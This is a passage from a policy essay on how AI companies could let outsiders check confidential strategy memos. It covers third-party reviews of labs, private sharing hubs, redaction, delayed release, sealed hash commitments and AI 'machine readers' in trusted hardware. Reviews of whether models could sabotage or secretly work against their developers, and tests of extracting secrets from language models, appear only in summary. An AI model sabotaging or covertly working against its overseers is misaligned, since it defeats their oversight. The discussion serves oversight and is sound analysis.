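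### Whether any of this reaches strategy

The next table compares the terms and the questions that the reviewers had to answer.

| Review | What the readers can see | Control over the verdict | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy on MIRI, 2016 | Four written results and one confidential presentation | Open Philanthropy's, after MIRI had read the text | Is the research good, and would it reduce risk? |
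| METR on Anthropic, 2025 | Unredacted report, internal evidence, one interview | Anthropic checked it for secrets | Could Opus 4 or 4.1 sabotage something important? |
| METR on Anthropic, spring 2026 | Internal evidence and answers to questions | Anthropic had a veto and didn't use it | How dangerous is Opus 4.6? |
| METR inside Anthropic | About what internal risk staff see, with three exceptions | METR's, apart from narrow redactions | What are the company's risks, incidents and practices? |
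| Apollo inside OpenAI | Selected models, data and monitoring systems | Apollo's, with redactions and limits on staff remarks | Could a model secretly work against OpenAI, and would anyone notice? |

Only Open Philanthropy asked whether the organisation was pursuing the right plan. The later reviewers mostly took the company's plan for granted and assessed how dangerous a model was. A company could pass all of these reviews and still be wrong to build its next model, for instance because it was drawing its rivals into a faster race.

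METR came close to assessing strategy once, when it agreed with Anthropic's claim that the risk from automated research would remain very low even if every AI developer had similar models and practices. That claim bears on whether other companies could safely copy Anthropic, but not on whether they would, or how much sooner dangerous systems would arrive if they did.

METR's researchers inside Anthropic have the best chance of reviewing strategy, because "practices" could include how the company decides on a release. But they have the same access as colleagues who work on alignment risk, who may never see a memo about a rival's progress. Apollo's assessment covers four claims about models, none about OpenAI's decisions. The accord's auditors are to assess safety practices. An annual audit under SB 315 would cover strategy only if the auditor had to examine why a company went ahead, as well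 as whether it followed its procedures.

So a company that wants outsiders to check its reasons for racing, pausing or releasing would have to ask them to. No arrangement in 2026 clearly asks for such a check.

### A private space that solved nobody's problem

A researcher who works alone has trouble finding a confidential reader at all. In *Private alignment research sharing and coordination*, porby proposed a central hub where anyone could easily submit work that might not be safe to publish, but access to that work would be hard to get. Each item could have its own access rules, and contracts would bind the readers. A few trusted people would look through submissions and tell authors about related work.

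porby then asked about a dozen people in the field. The general reaction was that the idea might have some value if enough people joined, but porby concluded that it solved no problem that any of them actually had. porby also expected that people in large organisations would submit nothing they wouldn't publish openly, and found nobody who was enthusiastic about coordinating the hub.

The reason is probably that porby asked people who didn't need the hub. Established researchers can already send a draft to colleagues they trust. The hub would have helped someone like the commenter who had been doing such research for only a few days, had ideas that might be harmful and wanted feedback before wasting months on them. Newcomers would submit most of the drafts, and established researchers would have to do most of the reading for little in return. The hub might work if somebody paid the readers,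 but porby doubted it made sense to pay highly trusted experts to coordinate instead of doing research.

Another participant objected that porby was asking the wrong question, because the problem belonged to the whole field and no individual would feel all of it. This participant preferred a single shared workspace without elaborate permissions. porby later agreed that this would be more practical, but wanted to know who would vet the members and what they would have to sign. A single workspace saves the coordinators time because every member can read everything. That makes it suitable for mildly sensitive work but a poor place for the frontier memo.

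### How the frontier memo could get a review

The frontier company doesn't need a hub. It needs about three readers for one document, and it can afford them.

A company that asks three outsiders to review its confidential strategy should not choose all of them itself. It could ask a critic of the strategy to nominate candidates, and reject only those with ties to a competitor. One reviewer should know how to forecast AI progress, another should have studied how AI companies respond to one another, and the third should have run safety work on a large system. Someone outside the company's strategy team should set the reviewers' fee before they start, and the fee should not depend on their verdict. A foundation could pay it.

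The readers would need more than the memo. To check the 12-month estimate, the forecaster would have to see the measurements of unreleased models and what staff have heard about the rival. To check that the company could use a six-month lead for safety work, the third reader would have to see the roadmap and talk to the people who would be under pressure to release. Those people would need a written promise that nobody will suffer for talking.

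The company would announce the review on the first day and give up any veto. It could remove facts that would help the rival, and the readers could describe the kind of facts removed. Each reader would separately publish a judgment of each premise as supported, unsupported, or impossible to assess with the access given. The company would then have to respond publicly.

Suppose two readers find the 12-month estimate reasonable and one thinks it's too short. All three accept that the rival is less careful. But the third reader finds that the roadmap schedules a product launch six weeks after the new system is ready, and nobody on the safety team has planned for a longer gap. The public then learns that the company's own plans don't support its main reason for racing, but not when either company expects to have the system. Reviewers asked only whether the company's current models were dangerous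 would have found nothing wrong.

Even a short verdict reveals some information. A rival who reads that the company doesn't really plan to wait may hurry too. The company could avoid this by changing its roadmap before the verdict is published, which would be a good result. The readers should then publish their original finding along with the change, as METR did with its two versions.

### Leaks, capture and the shortage of readers

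Every additional reader is another person who might talk. By Conjecture's arithmetic, adding three outsiders to 30 employees, each 99% reliable, lowers the chance that a secret stays safe from 74% to 72%. If only five people know the secret, adding the same three outsiders lowers it from 95% to 92%. This added risk is small for a trade secret, but it may be too much for something that could help cause a catastrophe. In that case, the author should look for one reader instead of three, or show the readers only the part that carries no such danger. porby sensibly points out that someone who wants an organisation's secrets would find it easier to hire one of its senior people than to run an elaborate spying operation. An AI company already takes the risk that anyone it employs could be hired away like this.

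Capture is the more serious worry. Evaluators depend on the companies for access and sometimes for money, and one who offends a company may not be invited back. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that "the problem, as always, is money". Some evidence suggests that capture isn't complete. METR called Anthropic's evidence inadequate in a review that Anthropic could have vetoed, and Anthropic later gave METR more access. But outsiders can't see the objections that a reviewer decided not to raise. A company could make reviewers less likely to hold back objections by guaranteeing their access for several years.

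There may also be too few people who can do the work. Open Philanthropy could find only one suitable outside academic for one of MIRI's papers. The security consultant Jacob Krell said of Anthropic's arrangement with METR that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. METR also works with several companies at once, so a blind spot shared by its researchers could let the same mistake go unnoticed at all of them.

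These shortages are worst for technical reviews of whole companies. Reviewing a single strategy memo is a far smaller job, and much of it doesn't require machine learning expertise. An economist who has studied how firms react to a competitor's investment, or a historian of arms races, could test the claim that the company isn't speeding up its rival. Probably very few of these economists and historians have ever been invited to do so.

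## Redaction, delayed release and sealed commitments

A company that is unwilling to show its strategy document to outside reviewers, even under a confidentiality agreement, can still give outsiders something to check. It could publish the document with parts removed, promise to publish it later, prove that it wrote it by a certain date, or have an AI system read it and report a verdict.

### Redaction

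An author who redacts a document publishes the argument but removes facts that are dangerous or commercially valuable, and labels each cut with the reason. Outside readers can test the remaining premises and check whether the conclusion follows, but they can't check the missing facts or tell whether the author removed an inconvenient one and called it dangerous.

A dispute over bird flu research shows how hard it is to redact well. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin each altered the H5N1 virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The teams submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature*. That December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the journals publish the general findings without the details needed to repeat the experiments. The journals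 delayed publication.

The plan needed a way to give the missing details to people with a good reason to see them, such as health officials watching for the same mutations in wild birds. No such system existed, and nobody had agreed who would qualify. At a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012, a group of mostly flu experts preferred full publication after a delay. At the end of March the American board considered revised manuscripts and reversed itself, voting unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. The revision made it clearer that Fouchier's virus had not killed the ferrets that caught it through the air, though many people had assumed it had. Both papers had come out in full by the end of June.

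The board's members were experts who had read the papers, and most still changed their minds within about three months. An author working alone is unlikely to judge the danger of each detail more reliably. Redaction would also have come too late to hide that such a virus was possible, because Fouchier had described his result at a conference in September 2011. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example from the Second World War. If the Manhattan Project had announced only that it had achieved a controlled chain reaction, rival programmes could have avoided unproductive lines of research.

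California now lets AI companies redact parts of the safety documents it requires them to publish. Under SB 53, a 2025 law, these include an annual framework in which large developers explain how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* says developers may redact text to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security. The law firm ZwillGen also lists public safety as a permitted reason for redacting the law's transparency documents. Developers must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the full text for five years, so an investigator could later compare the two versions. They may not redact a passage just because it is embarrassing, though a company could be tempted to call such a passage a trade secret.

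SB 53 does not require anyone to publish a document like the frontier memo, but the company could apply the same method to the memo. Two of its premises, that the rival is less careful and that staying ahead does not speed the rival up, rest on public evidence, so the company could publish them in full. Cutting the remark about carelessness would protect only the company's reputation.

The premise about the rival's timing needs cuts. The published version might read:

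> We expect a rival to reach this capability within (removed: trade secret). We base this on our own test results (removed: trade secret) and on what people in the industry have told us (removed: personal privacy). Our last four estimates of this kind were wrong by two months on average. If our lead were shorter than three months, we would no longer recommend this strategy.

Outsiders can't check the estimate, but anyone with evidence that the lead is under three months can now tell the company that its argument fails by its own standard.

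To support the premise about how it would use a six-month lead, the company can withhold its roadmap but still list the safety work it has in mind, how long each task would take and who can delay a launch. If the tasks add up to ten weeks, a reader can ask how the company would use the other sixteen.

The company must also make sure that the remaining text doesn't reveal what it cut. If the text gives any two of the company's own date, the rival's date and the length of the lead, a reader can calculate the third, so the company can publish at most one. Redaction won't help if the company's main fear is that the rival will read the argument and speed up, because the argument is the part it publishes.

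### Delayed release

Under delayed release, an author sets a date or an event after which the document comes out unless someone makes a case against it. MIRI's 2018 policy did the opposite, keeping documents private unless someone decided to release them. The difference matters most for documents that nobody gets round to revising. MIRI's staff never managed to revise "Six Dimensions", for example. If they had set a release date of November 2019, the rough draft would have come out two and a half years earlier than it did.

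Even a harmless document can stay private for years if someone has to decide to release it. If each year there is a 20% chance that someone finds the time to get it published, there is a 33% chance (0.8^5) that it is still private after five years, even though nobody has objected to releasing it.

Other fields have used fixed delays for years. Google's Project Zero, which looks for security flaws, normally gives a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. The US Federal Reserve publishes full transcripts of its monetary policy meetings after about five years. By then the transcripts no longer move markets, and economists can compare what the members believed with what happened. But the study Bostrom cited, which found signs that transcripts had stifled dissent, was about these delayed transcripts. Staff may write blander memos if they know strangers will read them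 in a few years.

The company could promise to publish the frontier memo as soon as either company announces the capability, or after 18 months if neither has. By then the 12-month estimate would have proved right or wrong, and most of the roadmap would be out of date.

Critics who see the memo this late can still improve the company's later decisions if it keeps facing the same question, though they can't recover the months it spent racing. Suppose the company reconsiders its strategy in months 0, 6, 12, 18, 24 and 30. If it publishes the first memo after 12 months and critics need another three to respond, their objections arrive in month 15, in time for the last three decisions. With a two-year delay, they arrive in month 27, in time for only the last one. Late critics do have one advantage over early ones, which is that they know when the rival arrived and how it responded to the company's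 releases.

Delayed release fails if postponement becomes routine. If any employee can postpone a memo without giving a reason, it is in practice secret by default again. The company could require an objector to say in writing which passage would harm whom, publish the rest on time and set a new date for that passage. Someone outside the strategy team should rule on the objection. The company could also drop its promise to publish, and outsiders wouldn't notice if they didn't know the memo existed. It should therefore announce at the start that the memo exists and when it will be released.

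### Sealed commitments

A sealed commitment gives dated proof that a text existed in a given form without revealing the text. A company that only announces a memo could still rewrite it before publication, but a sealed commitment would reveal the change. The usual tool is a cryptographic hash, a calculation that turns a text of any length into a short code (64 characters with SHA-256, a common version). The same text always produces the same code, and changing a comma produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover a text from its code or to find two texts with the same code.

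To seal a memo and later open it:

1. The author adds a long random string to the end of the memo.
2. A program calculates the hash of the memo and the string together.
3. The author publishes the hash somewhere that records the date and that the author cannot alter, such as a newspaper.
4. When the time comes, the author publishes the memo and the random string.
5. Anyone can calculate the hash again. If it matches the published one, the author had exactly this text by that date.

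The random string matters most for short texts. If the company seals the sentence "The rival will reach the capability in 12 months" without one, a rival that guesses the wording can calculate the hash for every number from 1 to 60 and find the match in a fraction of a second. A random string of 128 binary digits has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, and the rival would have to try them for each number. At a trillion attempts a second, trying them all for just one number would take around 10^19 years.

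Scientists sealed their discoveries long before computers. In 1676 Robert Hooke published the letters "ceiiinosssttuv", and two years later he revealed that they stood for *ut tensio, sic vis* ("as the extension, so the force"), his law of springs. The French Academy of Sciences has accepted sealed envelopes since the 18th century from people who want to prove they had an idea first. In February 1940 the mathematician Wolfgang Doeblin, then a soldier in the French army, sent the Academy an envelope about random processes. He died that June, and when the Academy opened the envelope in 2000, mathematicians found that he had anticipated important later work. The envelope established his priority, but for 60 years nobody could use his ideas or check them for mistakes.

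A dishonest forecaster can also exploit seals. He seals ten forecasts, each naming a different period for the rival's arrival, and later reveals only the correct one. Suppose a good forecaster picks the right period 60% of the time and a guesser 10% of the time, and a funder gives this person a 30% chance of being good. If he sealed a single forecast and it came true, the funder should raise that to:

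(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.72

If he secretly sealed all ten, he was certain to have a correct one whether or not he was any good, so a funder who knew this would stay at 30%.

An author could seal ten forecasts and later open only the one that came true. A registry can prevent this by listing every sealed commitment under its author's name, with a date by which the author has to open it. The registry should also group commitments by organisation, because ten colleagues could otherwise get around the rule by sealing one forecast each.

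*Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* (Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues) proposes that AI companies combine sealed commitments with delayed release. Researchers with a finding that could be misused would write it up, timestamp it and store it in an encrypted private repository, with their reasons for not publishing it. They would publish once another team had published something sufficiently similar. This would let them claim some credit for the discovery without helping less cautious developers. Economics has a partial precedent, since researchers there can register the plan of a trial and keep parts of it hidden until they have finished.

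Wasil and colleagues admit that somebody would have to judge what counts as similar, and that findings useful for safety might come out more slowly. Another problem is that if two teams seal the same finding and each waits for the other to publish, neither will. The proposal allows researchers to publish anyway after a set time but doesn't require it, so in this case the finding comes out only if one of the teams decides to release it.

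A seal proves a document's date and wording, but not its quality. For example, *Publication Policies* puts the chance of a leak at 60% when 100 people each have a 99.5% chance of keeping a secret. The correct figure is 39% (1 − 0.995^100), and roughly 60% is the chance that nobody leaks. A seal would have preserved this error, whereas any reader of the published paper can find it with a calculator. Similarly, if the frontier company seals its memo, outsiders can later confirm that it expected the rival within 12 months and did not invent the reason afterwards, but until then they can't tell whether the expectation was sensible.

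### Machine readers

A human reviewer remembers a confidential memo and might talk about it or take a job with a competitor. In principle, an AI system could read the memo, report a verdict and keep no memory of it. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a system. The memo's author and an outsider who wants it checked agree on a model, the exact question and the permitted answers. The model then reads the memo in an environment that neither of them can look into, gives one of the permitted answers and retains nothing. In one of the paper's examples, a regulator asks whether a business stores its customers' data dangerously and learns only "yes" or "no", without seeing the business's code.

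The environment would probably be a trusted execution environment, which is hardware that keeps data hidden even from whoever runs the machine and can sign a certificate identifying the program that ran. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) presents a working prototype whose certificates contain hashes of the model, the input and the output. If the frontier company had already sealed its memo, an outsider could use such a certificate to confirm that the model had read the sealed version.

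Duddu and He tested small language models on tasks such as answering questions about a private passage. Given prompts designed to extract secrets, the unprotected models revealed some in 59–100% of their answers. Retraining the models and adding a second model to check and rewrite the answers reduced this to 1–3%. A typical answer took 10 to 12 seconds, or about 40 if it needed rewriting. Purely cryptographic methods, which don't require trust in the hardware, can take about five minutes for each word or part of a word.

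These results cover only secrets that a program had flagged in advance, mostly names, places and dates, so Duddu and He warn that their figures are a lower bound on the true leakage. The secret in a strategy memo may be an inference, such as that the rival will be late because its best engineers have left. A filter that looks for names could miss it.

The prototype also had to find answers in a text rather than judge an argument. Shumailov and colleagues did test judgement by asking a model whether colourings of 1,000 random networks obeyed a simple rule, and it was right only 35% of the time. It was a small model from 2024, so the result is weak evidence about today's best systems. None of these experiments tested whether a machine reader can reliably tell a good strategy memo from a bad one.

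A narrow factual question is more promising. The outsider could ask whether the frontier company's roadmap sets aside six months for safety work between finishing the system and launching it. A "no" would expose a serious weakness in the memo without revealing any dates. The certificate would prove which file the model had read, but the company could have supplied a roadmap it doesn't follow. A human reviewer who can talk to the staff is more likely to discover that.

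The number of questions needs a limit too. If the rival's arrival date is a whole number of months from 1 to 60, six yes-or-no questions are enough to find it, because each can halve the remaining possibilities and 2^6 is 64.

Fixed questions can also miss important facts that the questioner doesn't know to ask about. Stephenson and colleagues give the example of a buyer looking for a forklift. The seller proves that a product can lift 10,000 pounds and uses little petrol. Both proofs are sound, but the buyer pays for the product and receives an elephant. Similarly, an outsider who asks only about the frontier company's roadmap may never learn that the estimate of the rival's timing came from one rumour.

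Their own solution is to let an AI agent see everything and bargain on its owner's behalf. An inventor who describes an idea to an investor risks having it stolen, so may say nothing. In their model, both send agents into a protected environment. The inventor's agent reveals the idea, and the environment deletes everything if the agents don't agree on a price. If the idea is worth $100 with the investor's help and $40 without it, an inventor who stays silent gets $40. In the protected environment, the agents split the extra $60 equally, so the inventor gets $70 and the investor $30. Two AI companies could conceivably use the same arrangement to find out whether each would slow down if the other did, without revealing their plans if the answer was no.

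This is an economic model and not a finished product, and it includes a limit on how valuable a secret the hardware can protect. The secret is split among machines from several providers, so that k of them would have to collude to steal it. If there is a chance p of detecting each colluder, and detection costs each of them a penalty C, theft doesn't pay as long as the secret is worth no more than:

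k × C × (1 − (1 − p)^k) / (1 − p)^k

With three colluders, a 50% chance of detecting each and a penalty of $10 million, the limit is $210 million. A penalty can deter a thief who wants money, but it gives much less protection to a document that could help someone cause a catastrophe, because that person may not care about the fine.

Agents would also have to recognise when it is safe to share information. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, had ten language models play the inventor's agent and scored how much each revealed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). The average was 0.30 when the prompt said there was no protected environment and 0.45 when it said, without proof, that there was one. A certificate that passed its check raised the average only to 0.47. Seven models revealed more after seeing it, but three revealed less. When the certificate failed, all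 ten revealed less and the average fell to 0.09. The certificates and the environment were simulated. If real agents behave this way, they may refuse to share what a reviewer needs, or share it because of an unproven claim that the environment is protected.

An author could also game a review done by an AI model. In Shumailov and colleagues' scheme, the author knows the model and the question, and so can rewrite a memo until a private copy of the model gives a favorable answer. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) addresses this risk in grant applications by hiding the model and the scoring rules from applicants. A strategy author might reasonably hesitate to submit a secret document to an unknown model, but a trusted third party could choose the model and the question.

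Hardware for protected execution exists, but using it for confidential review would take work. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four AI vendors it examined offered protected execution through its ordinary API, so an outsider can't simply rent a leading model as a confidential reader. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks from 2025 that extract secrets from protected memory using a device plugged into the machine. Because these attacks require physical access, the machine should be in a guarded data centre that belongs to neither side. Some researchers hope to rely on mathematics instead. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) explores whether someone can check an AI system's output quickly while the underlying data stay confidential, but this work is theoretical.

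### Matching the mechanism to the reason

An author can combine these mechanisms, for instance by publishing a redacted memo now, sealing the full text and setting a date for its release. The reason for keeping the document private determines which of them are worth using.

| Reason for secrecy | Redaction | Delayed release | Sealed commitment | Machine reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard to the public | Works if the danger is in the details, not in the idea | Only if the danger will pass | Safe, but nobody can check the reasoning | Unproven, and a leak could be disastrous |
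| Trade secret | Good: cut the figures and keep the argument | Good, since most secrets lose their value | Safe, and later proves what the company believed | Possible for a few narrow questions |
| Bargaining position | Difficult, because the secret is often the conclusion | Good once the talks have ended | Good for showing later what the limit was | Risky: even one answer may hint at the limit |
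| Reputation | Poor: the author would cut the criticism | Good if an outsider controls the date | Weak unless the author has to open it | Possible if the author can't suppress the verdict |
| Contract | Possible if the contract covers only some passages | Good if the contract has an end date | Usually possible, since the hash reveals no text | Depends on the wording of the contract |
| Personal privacy | Good if the cuts also remove indirect clues | Poor: the wait may last a lifetime | Safe, but of little use to critics | Possible: names are what filters catch best |
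| Cost of tidying up | Adds work | Best: the rough draft comes out on the date | Cheap, but publishing the draft is better | Unnecessary |
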